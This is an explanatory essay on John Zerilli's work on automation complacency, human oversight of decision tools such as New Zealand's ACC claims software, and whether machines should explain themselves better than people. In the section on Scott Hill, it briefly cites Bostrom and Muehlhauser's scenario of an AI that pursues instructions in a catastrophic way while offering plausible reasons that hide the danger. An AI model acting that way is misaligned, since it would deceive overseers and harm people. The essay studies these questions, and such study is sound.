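# John Zerilli on human control, automation complacency and A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence

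## Who is John Zerilli, and what does he mean by the control problem?

John Zerilli is a philosopher and legal scholar who writes about what happens when people share decisions with computers. He is known in AI ethics largely for two co-authored papers, one from 2018 on how much explanation people should demand of machines and one from 2019 on why people supervise reliable machines badly. He also wrote *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers, with six co-authors. MIT Press published it in 2021.

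Zerilli was a lawyer before he became an academic. He began as a judicial clerk, spent three years as a lawyer and joined the Sydney bar in 2011, according to King's College London's profile, *Dr John Zerilli*. As a barrister he worked mostly in equity and commercial law and advised on some administrative and public law matters, according to King's description of him for online students. He then took a doctorate in cognitive science and philosophy, and did research at Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. He is now Senior Lecturer in Digital Law at King's, where he directs the online master's degree in that subject, though older pages still list him at Edinburgh.

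The arguments in both papers are the joint work of Zerilli and three co-authors who were then working together on AI and law at the University of Otago in New Zealand: Alistair Knott, a computer scientist; James Maclaurin, a philosopher; and Colin Gavaghan, a legal scholar.

### A phrase with two meanings

The group's 2019 paper *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, published in *Minds and Machines*, defines the control problem as the tendency of people who oversee a reliable machine to become "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident". Diffident here means too timid to overrule the machine.

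Zerilli's group uses "the control problem" to describe a situation in which a machine works as designed and is nearly always right, and the person who is supposed to catch its occasional mistakes has stopped looking. Even a car that keeps its own lane is advanced enough to cause this problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), for the question of how people could control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. The fear in that debate is that a powerful system will pursue goals its makers never wanted.

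The group studies human–machine systems, in which a person and a machine, such as a pilot and an autopilot, depend on each other to get a task done. They are mainly interested in decision tools, software that makes or advises on decisions about a person or case. One example is a program that estimates for a judge how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

The two most important lapses are automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency means no longer actively monitoring a machine because you assume it is working, as when a night guard stops glancing at the alarm panel. Automation bias means trusting a machine's output over other evidence, including your own senses, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

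Zerilli gave the same two definitions in May 2019 to a conference of New Zealand's in-house lawyers. His slides, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), also explain that under public law, an official who rubber-stamps a computer's advice may have improperly delegated the decision or "fettered" a discretion, which means blindly following a fixed policy where the law requires judgement in each case. On this view, complacency could make a decision unlawful even if the computer was right.

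The 2019 paper gives examples of decision tools that already seemed to have this effect. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare staff software to help decide which hotline calls to follow up, and the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reported that caseworkers felt tempted to adjust their estimates of risk to match the model's. In Washington, D.C., officials used another system for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system.

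### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers and industrial psychologists saw all this decades earlier. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants and flight decks by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The chief irony, she wrote, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

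Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate everything possible and leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operators watch the system and take over when it breaks down. Automating the easy parts of the job also takes away the practice that made the hard parts manageable. Bainbridge thought this was one of the worst types of job, both very boring and very responsible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

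Zerilli's group applied this to machine learning, software that extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They saw no reason to suspect that newer systems would make people any less complacent than older ones had. In 2019 they were arguing by analogy from decades of work in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, and they remarked that the problem had received little serious attention in machine learning.

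### Capacity, attention, currency and attitude

The group divided the trouble with monitoring into four difficulties, three of which Bainbridge had set out at some length.

Capacity concerns what a supervisor can follow. In high-frequency trading, software buys and sells faster than anyone can track. By the time someone has diagnosed a fault, the software may have made many more trades, some of which exploit the failure. Slower systems pose a similar problem. If a firm installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it can hardly rely on human judgement to tell when the computer is wrong. Bainbridge called such supervision an "impossible task". A supervisor can at most judge whether the output looks acceptable.

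Attention fails even when the supervisor understands everything on the screen. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance going back to 1950 and concluded that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The group's modern example is the driver of a partly automated car, who may take hands and feet off the controls but must still watch the road. If control suddenly returns to the driver, their workload goes from almost nothing to very high in moments.

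The group uses "currency" to mean whether skills are up to date. When an experienced plant operator changes a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a novice when they take over, at a moment when something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge also passed on a worry that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had the chance to learn those skills.

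Bainbridge treated the difficulty of attitude only in passing, when she remarked that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. They start to assume that the machine is infallible, and they stop checking it. Unlike a bored operator, who may want to watch but be unable to, a complacent one sees no need. The group point out that the effect reverses with a less reliable machine, because people who expect errors look for them. Up to a point, therefore, making a machine more reliable makes human supervision worse.

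Zerilli and his colleagues concentrate on attitude because most research in human factors, the branch of psychology that studies people working with machines, had done so since 1983. They add that the four difficulties worsen one another. A supervisor who can't follow a system is more likely to overrate it, for instance, so a remedy for one difficulty may ease the others. Arguably a better reason, which they leave mostly implicit, is that attitude is the difficulty that carries over most easily from the control room to the office. A judge with a risk score doesn't have to keep watch for half an hour or follow split-second trades. She could spend all afternoon on the prisoner's file, but she may have no inclination to doubt the score.

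### How strong was the evidence?

For the psychology, the group relied heavily on *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments to that date. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. It appeared when people were doing several things at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. It led people to make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice.

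If complacency appears when people are busy with other tasks, as that last finding suggests, it looks like a problem of attention, which is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's own model. The group answer that operators only let other work distract them when they already believe the machine doesn't need watching. This fits the finding that people watch less reliable machines more closely, and a remark elsewhere in the review that both complacency and bias arise from too much trust. Still, belief and attention are hard to separate here, and the group's classification is less conclusive than it may appear.

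They also slightly overstate the point about expertise. They write that the problem seems to afflict experts as much as novices, but the review's summary is only that it occurs in both. Later work supports the weaker wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong.

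Automation bias also depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. The four without it had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine with it had given online gig workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the bias found in laboratories may arise because participants have no reason to care about the task.

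### Do people supervise current AI any better?

An experiment from October 2026 comes close to the situation the group described. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. Each person worked through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, along with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other two, the code contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

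Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

The order of the tasks seems to have made a difference. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The attitudinal account predicts roughly this pattern, because a failure would put people on their guard and a single success would relax them again. But only six people had the sequence with a correct task in between, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

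The experiment broadly supports the older findings. Skill helped, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the silent defects, compared with about 17% for beginners. Both groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The results fit the 2019 paper less well in one respect. The group define complacent people as having stopped monitoring actively, but most of these participants were still doing so. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, though often it was the wrong thing, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own work. One billing program ignored refunds, which participants could have exposed by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. In five cases participants produced evidence that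 revealed the defect but did not see what it meant. These failures look at least as much like a lack of capacity as too much trust, which suggests that the group's focus on attitude may leave out a good part of what goes wrong when people supervise current AI.

Training people to use AI has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no comparison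 group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than trusting bad advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that trust in a chatbot tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of error. The older idea that trust grows as a machine proves itself is therefore the one most in need of revision. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded people 48% of the time.

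The questions were hard. Students who tried them unaided in an earlier test got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Even so, the result bears on the group's claim that an obviously poor machine keeps its supervisors alert, because the errors have to be obvious to the supervisors themselves. After ten correct suggestions at the start, the radiologists kept following a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

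Some evidence points the other way. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and 1,592 members of the public made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The public followed incorrect advice in only 9% of trials, and both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. Answering before they saw the advice may have made them harder to sway. The study also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, so its results don't apply to the guard who has stopped looking at the panel.

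How strongly people defer evidently depends a good deal on how the work is arranged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they already viewed AI favourably, which illustrates the group's attitudinal difficulty. They were also less likely to do so when a correction took extra effort, and a designer can change how much effort it takes.

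## When does Zerilli think a decision should be handed to a machine?

Zerilli and his co-authors don't think anyone can solve the control problem. In the 2019 paper they treat complacency as a persistent tendency in people whose only job is to watch a machine that usually works. They advise arranging the work so that this tendency does less harm. Where mistakes would be serious, they would not generally let a tool replace a person unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert.

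They also assume that people should always keep meaningful human control. By this they mean that a system does what its operators want, and that the operators can correct or stop it in time to prevent the worst effects of a fault. Assigning a person to watch the system isn't enough, since a complacent person won't notice when something needs correcting.

### Three ways around the problem

The group list three options. One is to use a tool so plainly fallible that nobody would trust it blindly. Another is to automate only parts of a decision and leave the person real work on the rest. The last is to wait for a tool with "near perfect (better-than-human)" reliability, because they argue that complacency then poses almost no danger. They thought automatic gearboxes had reached that threshold and self-driving cars had not.

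The group recommend even a poor tool when it may draw on information that people lack. A program that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, for example, finds patterns in databases far too large for a judge to read. The judge still has to answer the same question, so the program's role is a bit like that of an expert witness. The group urge great caution even here, because complacency may return unnoticed as such tools improve. They suggest that officials could form their own view before they look at the score, but admit that this comes close to telling officials not to use the tool.

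A middling tool can be the worst choice. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases, and a person working without the tool would get 500 of them wrong.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Tool's errors | Share the monitor catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 500 |
| Weak tool, alert monitor | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Fairly reliable tool, complacent monitor | 800 | 20% | 640 |
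| Very reliable tool, no checking | 100 | 0% | 100 |

The fairly reliable tool makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the weak one, but more than three times as many get past the monitor. The office would do better with no tool than with the fairly reliable one. The monitor would have to catch 37.5% of that tool's errors to match the unaided person, and 75% to match the result with the weak tool.

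The example's conclusion depends on its made-up catch rates. It also assumes that monitors never overturn a correct answer, that every mistake is equally bad and that the monitor's time doesn't matter. Ignoring the monitor's time makes the weak tool look better than it is, because anyone who can spot 90% of its errors is probably deciding most of the cases afresh. People also have to realise that a weak tool is weak, which they often failed to do with the always-wrong chatbot that Jones and colleagues tested.

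### Dividing the work

The group prefers complementary allocation, in which person and machine each handle the parts of a decision they do best. If a decision has four parts, the person might take three and leave the fourth entirely to the machine, which is better at it. At a border, an automatic gate can check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs do the jobs that no machine does well. Where person and machine are about equally competent, they can pass the work back and forth, as a driver does by switching cruise control on and off. This helps people keep their skills, but it is dangerous if one side is much worse at the job.

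Splitting a decision into parts does not prevent complacency. If the passport gate is usually right but still needs watching, the officer has to monitor it again, this time while doing other work. The group therefore want each automated part to pass the better-than-human test separately. Splitting helps because a good enough tool is more likely to exist for a narrow task than for a broad one.

Zerilli and his co-authors think people should keep the parts of a decision that really call for communication, empathy or intuition. They think intuition may be an excellent way to cast an actor but a very bad way to predict whether a man with a history of mental illness will reoffend.

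### New Zealand's claims tool

The paper's main example comes from the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs New Zealand's compulsory no-fault injury scheme. ACC receives about two million claims a year, and at the time it accepted about 96% of them. Staff processed every claim by hand until September 2018, when ACC introduced software that could accept a claim or refer it to staff, but could not decline one.

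As the group describe it, each claim goes through three checkpoints. The software first checks that the form is complete. It then looks for words that place the accident in a known category, such as a fall or a rugby accident. Finally, it applies two statistical models, the first of which uses 12 million past claims to estimate how likely ACC would be to accept this one. If the score falls below a threshold, the second model estimates how complex the claim is, and the software still accepts it if it is simple. The remaining claims go to staff.

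ACC (2018) gave a slightly different account in its technical summary. It uses the accident categories for injury statistics, not to approve claims, although certain words in the description lower the acceptance score. Only claims just below the threshold go to the complexity model. Those well below it go to staff, even if they are simple.

The acceptance score is a sum of weights for the diagnosis, the clinic's record, the delay in lodging the claim and a few other factors. The diagnosis counts for much more than everything else combined. Very rare diagnoses carry such a large negative weight that a person always sees the claim. If someone claims for both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning, the ankle claim would probably be accepted on its own, but the whole claim goes to staff because of the poisoning.

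The group admired the limit on the tool's powers, which they thought had turned a potentially high-stakes decision into a very low-stakes one. But Maclaurin had earlier spoken for Otago researchers who warned about another of ACC's prediction tools, according to Scoop's *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned*. The lawyer Warren Forster was less impressed by the new software, arguing that ACC had relied on inaccurate data and had not fully considered human rights, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*.

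The limit on the tool's powers probably matters more than its accuracy, because a mistaken referral delays the claimant's answer by a day or so and a mistaken acceptance mainly costs ACC money. According to ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018), the complexity model accepts marginal claims when that is cheaper than investigating them.

In tests where the software accepted 80% of eligible diagnoses, ACC had later declined only 218 of the 102,718 it accepted, mostly because of new information. That is an error rate of about 0.2%, but accepting every claim would have given an error rate of only about 4%. ACC also built the model to predict ACC's own decisions, so agreement with those decisions can't show that the tool makes better ones. The group write that people can't do the tool's share of the work as accurately or as quickly, but ACC's figures support only the claim about speed.

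The tool still seems to be in use. ACC's *Explaining your claim information*, a page for claimants last published in March 2024, describes both scores. ACC's *Injury claim statistics* show that in 2025 it accepted 65% of straightforward new claims within a minute. In 2018, ACC hoped to eventually automate up to 80% of acceptances.

Staff still monitored some of the machine's decisions. Under a procedure that ACC last edited in February 2023, they checked automatic acceptances that had only just passed the threshold, where mistakes were most likely. ACC expected to drop this step once it was confident in the tool.

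### Does a referral make a claim look suspect?

If the tool quickly accepts most claims, staff may come to think there is something wrong with the others. As a precaution, ACC hid the scores from the staff who decide referred claims. But they still know the software didn't accept these claims, because the procedure they follow, ACC's *Assess Claim for Cover* (2024), applies only to claims it didn't accept.

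Staff would also have some reason to be suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that four claims in every 100 deserve to fail and the tool correctly accepts 80. The four bad claims are now among the remaining 20, so staff who used to see one bad claim in 25 see one in five. They could easily become too quick to decline the other 16. The procedure requires them to check the claim against the criteria for cover and ask for any missing information. It doesn't require them to count a referral against the claimant, though they must decline the claim if nobody can supply the missing information.

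ACC expected to decline about as many claims as before. It reports accepting 99% of new claims in 2025, which gives no sign that refusals rose, but that figure may not cover the same mix of claims as the older 96%.

The worry is more pressing with a separate AI tool that ACC rolled out in June 2026. Bradley (2026) reported in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* that it searches the records of people who receive weekly compensation for minor injuries and flags claims that staff might suspend. ACC says the tool makes no recommendations, but in the trial it labelled each claim "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess", and those marked "suspend" went to staff for review. ACC told staff who referred a claim to a clinical adviser to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which comes close to assuming the answer. The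 pre-written question for the adviser was more neutral.

Advisers recommended suspending 23.5% of the claims the tool chose, compared with about 15% under manual review. The tool may be better at finding claims that no longer qualify, or its label may have influenced the people who reviewed them. The percentages are consistent with either explanation. ACC listed over-reliance among the risks.

Staff don't act on every flag. In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, Walton (2026) reports that an ACC executive said humans still make all the decisions and that half of the roughly 2,100 flagged claims led to no change. The executive couldn't say how many of the other claimants had lost support and how many had gained it.

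Neither ACC tool can turn anyone down. But the worst the 2018 tool can do directly to a claimant is leave the decision to a person, whereas the new one selects people who may lose their income. Leaving the final decision to a person keeps the stakes low only if the machine's mistakes don't harm the people it selects.

### Accountability, extra monitors and planted errors

The group also considered ways to make supervisors more attentive, but doubted most of them. Accountability had the best evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so random audits might help. But the study did not show whether accountability also reduces complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey cautioned that its results were not conclusive.

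Adding a second person to monitor the system doesn't seem to work, because people make less effort when they share a task, and they may do the same when they share it with a machine. The group also doubted that warnings would help, because instructions had helped little in experiments. Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires judges to receive a list of cautions when they use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to inform sentences. The group thought it was unclear whether such lists help.

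Zerilli and his co-authors were more hopeful about catch trials, in which an organisation deliberately plants errors to keep its supervisors alert. They classed this with the use of weak tools, because it in effect secretly makes a reliable machine less reliable. They wanted more research before anyone recommended it.

Planted errors might keep people alert only briefly. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the alertness that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task. If that small result holds up, planted errors would have to be frequent, and someone would have to make sure none reached a real patient or claimant.

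### Is better than human good enough?

The group treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard, but a tool can easily meet one and not the other. In the invented office, a tool that got 400 cases wrong would beat the unaided person, who gets 500 wrong. If a complacent monitor caught 20% of the tool's errors, 320 would remain. The office should probably prefer that tool to the person, but it would still have reason to worry about complacency.

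The paper's own examples are not nearly perfect in the ordinary sense. The group thought that software for predicting court rulings was arguably approaching the threshold. They cited one program that was 79% accurate on cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and another that predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings, compared with 60% for 83 legal experts. The group argued that if the software's lead over experts grew any wider, it presumably wouldn't matter much if people simply followed it.

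The gap between machine and human was already wider in the group's medical example. They cited AI systems that could detect Alzheimer's disease with over 80% accuracy up to a decade before symptoms appeared, and wrote that even the best pathologist came nowhere near this. Such a system can still get nearly one case in five wrong, despite being far better than any doctor.

A doctor who often overruled the software would probably do more harm than good. This supports the group's conclusion, but not for the reason they give. The software still makes plenty of errors, and complacency does little damage only if the supervisor couldn't have found them. Accuracy figures alone don't show whether doctors could, because some of the mistakes might be obvious to a doctor who has other test results. A better threshold would be whether a person's checking improves on what the machine achieves alone.

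### Who may correct the machine?

The group want people to be able to correct or stop a system. They also want to bar people from interfering with the machine's share of the work, and perhaps in many cases from seeing its output, because human adjustments tend to introduce errors. These demands conflict if they apply to the same person, but not if a claims officer leaves individual acceptances alone while managers can change the threshold or send claims back to staff. ACC designed its 2018 tool to allow both. The group don't spell out this division of authority, but their position seems to need it.

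Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction explicit in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, someone can override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people look for problems across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers form a further layer by enforcing laws and contracts.

Gaube and colleagues also rank three goals of human oversight by difficulty. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the machine reaches its limits. Error detection is harder. Synergy is the hardest, because people must trust the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, ideally so well that the pair outperform either alone. ACC's 2018 tool mostly requires handover, whereas a doctor who tried to improve on the Alzheimer's software would need synergy. The framework is a proposal and doesn't show that people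 can achieve synergy.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can reliably do even the simpler checking that governments ask of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Most of the research suggested that people couldn't do what these policies expected. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

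Zerilli's group would agree with much of this, but they disagree with Green about weak tools. They would cautiously allow one if it kept the person alert, while Green thinks a government should not use an untrustworthy algorithm at all, even with human oversight. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify any tool for high-stakes decisions in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then wait for public review and approval.

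For government decisions, Green is right about the burden of proof. The weak tool in the invented example does well only because its monitor catches 90% of its errors, and no agency should assume a rate like that without evidence. ACC met part of Green's standard in 2018, when it published its technical summary and privacy assessment before the claims tool went live. It has been less open about its newer tool. Bradley pieced together how that tool works from internal documents in which ACC had redacted the prompts. One of the risks ACC identified after the trial was that it had not clearly explained to its own staff how the tool was used.

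## Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

Green's proposal would make an agency justify a tool before using it. Someone who loses a benefit or is denied parole usually wants a narrower explanation of why the decision went against them. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan consider how good that explanation should be in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (published online in 2018 and in print in 2019). They argue that people demand more transparency from machines than from officials who make the same decisions, and that this double standard is mostly unjustified.

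Their main concern was deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. These networks consist of simple units joined by links, and they learn by adjusting the strength of those links. Nobody writes their rules in advance, so even their developers can find it hard to say why they produced a given result. In 2018 a House of Lords committee in Britain thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee was prepared to delay some uses of neural networks, and it wanted regulators in fields such as law, medicine and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if these were less accurate. The group objected that human professionals in those fields can't give that sort of explanation either.

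### How well do people explain their own decisions?

The group begin with evidence that the reasons people give often leave out what influenced their decisions. A loan officer may form a view in the first few seconds, and one researcher they quote thought that a well-dressed young applicant had a better chance than an unshaven one. Research suggests that pretrial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, however hard both try to be impartial. A judge may decide what result is fair and then search the precedents for support. Even a judge who states how much weight each factor carried can't report how her brain arrived at those weights.

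Appeals catch only some of this. Higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, and the losing party often needs permission to appeal. Committees make their members give reasons, but not necessarily good ones. The group cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone in if they added the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

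This evidence shows that the reasons people give can be unreliable, but it is not enough to support the group's conclusion that machines do better than people, or only a little worse, because they had no measurements comparing the two. The photocopier experiment also shows that listeners accept poor reasons, not that speakers are mistaken about their own.

The next step in the argument doesn't depend on those numbers. People accept a few sentences from a parole board about its main considerations, even though they know little about what its members were thinking. The group argue that if this is enough from the board, it should be enough from software that does the same job.

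### Why Mary stayed in

The group describe this kind of explanation using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances" for explaining and predicting behaviour. Suppose Mary stayed at home on Saturday night. An explanation from the physical stance would describe her as matter, in terms of physics and chemistry. An explanation from the design stance would describe how the parts of her brain work together to produce her behaviour. An explanation from the intentional stance would cite her beliefs and desires, such as her belief that she spent too much the week before and her desire to save for a home.

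The explanation from the intentional stance is by far the most useful to Mary's friends, even though it doesn't mention neurons. It includes only the considerations that mattered, and it explains why she stayed in rather than going out, which is likely what they want to know.

According to the group, official decisions take the same form as Mary's. A sentencing judge has more beliefs to report, about the law and the offender, but they are still beliefs. Nobody asks the judge for a design-level explanation, an account of how the parts of her brain produced the sentence. The group therefore see no reason to treat such an explanation as the ideal for machines. They would prefer a summary of which factors mattered and how much.

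### An explanation from a car insurer

Their example comes from Reuben Binns and colleagues, who in 2018 described four ways for a car insurer to explain why a driver had not qualified for its lowest price.

| Style of explanation | What the driver learns |
|---|---|
| Influence of each factor | Age and driving experience greatly reduced the predicted risk of an accident, while night trips and monthly mileage increased it |
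| What would change the result | The driver would have got the cheapest price with 10% or less of driving at night, or with 700 miles a month or fewer |
| Similar groups | 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night got the cheapest price |
| A similar case | Claire, aged 38, drove 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night and had one accident in the following year |

The group particularly favour the first two styles. A driver could use them to correct a wrong mileage figure or to decide to drive less at night. Neither shows how the software combined the factors, but a human underwriter couldn't show how his own brain combined them either.

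For a simple tool, such a list can be exact. ACC's 2018 claims tool adds up weights, so anyone with access to the model can see what each factor contributed. With a neural network, someone usually has to estimate each factor's influence from outside, for instance by changing the inputs and watching the output. The group thought these methods were already usable and improving quickly. Much of the later debate is about whether such an estimate really gives the reason for a decision.

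### Where the group allow stricter rules

The group support a legal right to an explanation and dispute only its form. They also accept that people may value explanations for their own sake, as part of respect and due process.

Zerilli and his co-authors want scrutiny to rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. For parole or medical screening, they favour a "Rolls Royce standard" that combines certification with continued checks on performance, such as independent reviews and published reasons. For software that ranks web pages, certification alone may be enough. They think a program that can affect millions of people should face the stricter standard, but so should a supreme court, which can affect as many.

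They also thought that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulation could then aim to bring out the best in them. But they saw no similar case for stricter rules about explanation, because as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines had the potential to be more transparent than people.

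### A plane crash and a picture of a dog

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh made that argument in a reply in the journal *AI & Society*. Their main example is the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the aircraft's angle in flight relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down.

From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is accurate but limited, and it doesn't help anyone prevent another crash. To do that, engineers need to know that the design let one faulty sensor cause a disaster.

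Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can inspect and change software far more easily than a brain. People are therefore more responsible for how machines decide than for how other people do, and should by default demand more transparency from machines. Other considerations, such as the loss of a powerful tool that nobody can fully explain, can outweigh this default.

The crash shows that somebody needs a design-level explanation, though perhaps not the person Zerilli's group had in mind. An investigator is looking for a fault, while a claimant wants to know whether a decision was fair. The point about responsibility is harder to answer. If an agency can easily get a fuller explanation, the limits of the human brain are a poor reason not to ask for it.

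Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems whose reasons nobody can put into words. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, using the colours of 1,200 pixels. Somewhere inside it, a decisive feature might be

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³,

where each x stands for the colour of one pixel. This matches no human concept, so there is no recognisable belief to attribute to the network. It may be true that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but that is little help in predicting what it will make of the next picture. On Dennett's own account, the intentional stance applies only where it helps to predict behaviour. Researchers could approximate the feature in ordinary words, but Günther and Kasirzadeh object that nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful.

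This objection is weaker against the car insurer, whose software starts from facts a driver already understands. But a deep network might combine age, mileage and night trips in ways that a short list can't capture.

### Is human opacity safer?

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill doesn't dispute that machines can be as transparent as people, but he argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in a machine. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved over a long time and are much the same in everyone, while AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.

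Hill's extreme case comes from Bostrom and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who fear that an AI might carry out its instructions in a strange way that destroys humanity, for example by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose that, even if we know little about the official's brain. If the AI could also give plausible reasons for its decisions, the danger would be harder to spot. Hill points out that comparing machines with people doesn't answer this fear, though he doesn't try to show that the fear is justified.

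Hill makes a similar point about discrimination. Zerilli's group had argued that people are biased too, and that machines often pick up their bias from human data. Hill replies that machines may also develop new forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for.

Human judgement has caused plenty of disasters, so "familiar" describes it more accurately than "safe". Familiarity still counts for something, because courts have had centuries to learn how judges go wrong. The group's rule that scrutiny should rise with the stakes doesn't accommodate Hill, because a parole decision has the same stakes whether a person or a machine makes it. The chance of a bizarre mistake may differ, and the rule takes no account of that.

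### What Zerilli still defends

Zerilli (2022) defends a more careful version of the argument in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, which he wrote alone. He had finished the paper by late 2020 and doesn't discuss either critique, but much of it is relevant to them.

Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified if it is short enough to understand and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. It can leave out most of what happens inside the system and idealise the rest. Describing the system in terms of beliefs and desires is a convenient way to do this, but he accepts that other terms may work just as well.

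Prediction matters because it lets us check an explanation. If night driving really kept someone from getting the lowest price, driving less at night should change the result. But prediction isn't enough by itself, because an exact copy of the software would predict every decision without helping anyone understand them.

Zerilli's clearest example is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the huskies did not. Researchers used a method called LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input affects the output, and found that the network was relying on the snow. Anyone who doesn't know how the network works inside can still see that this is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

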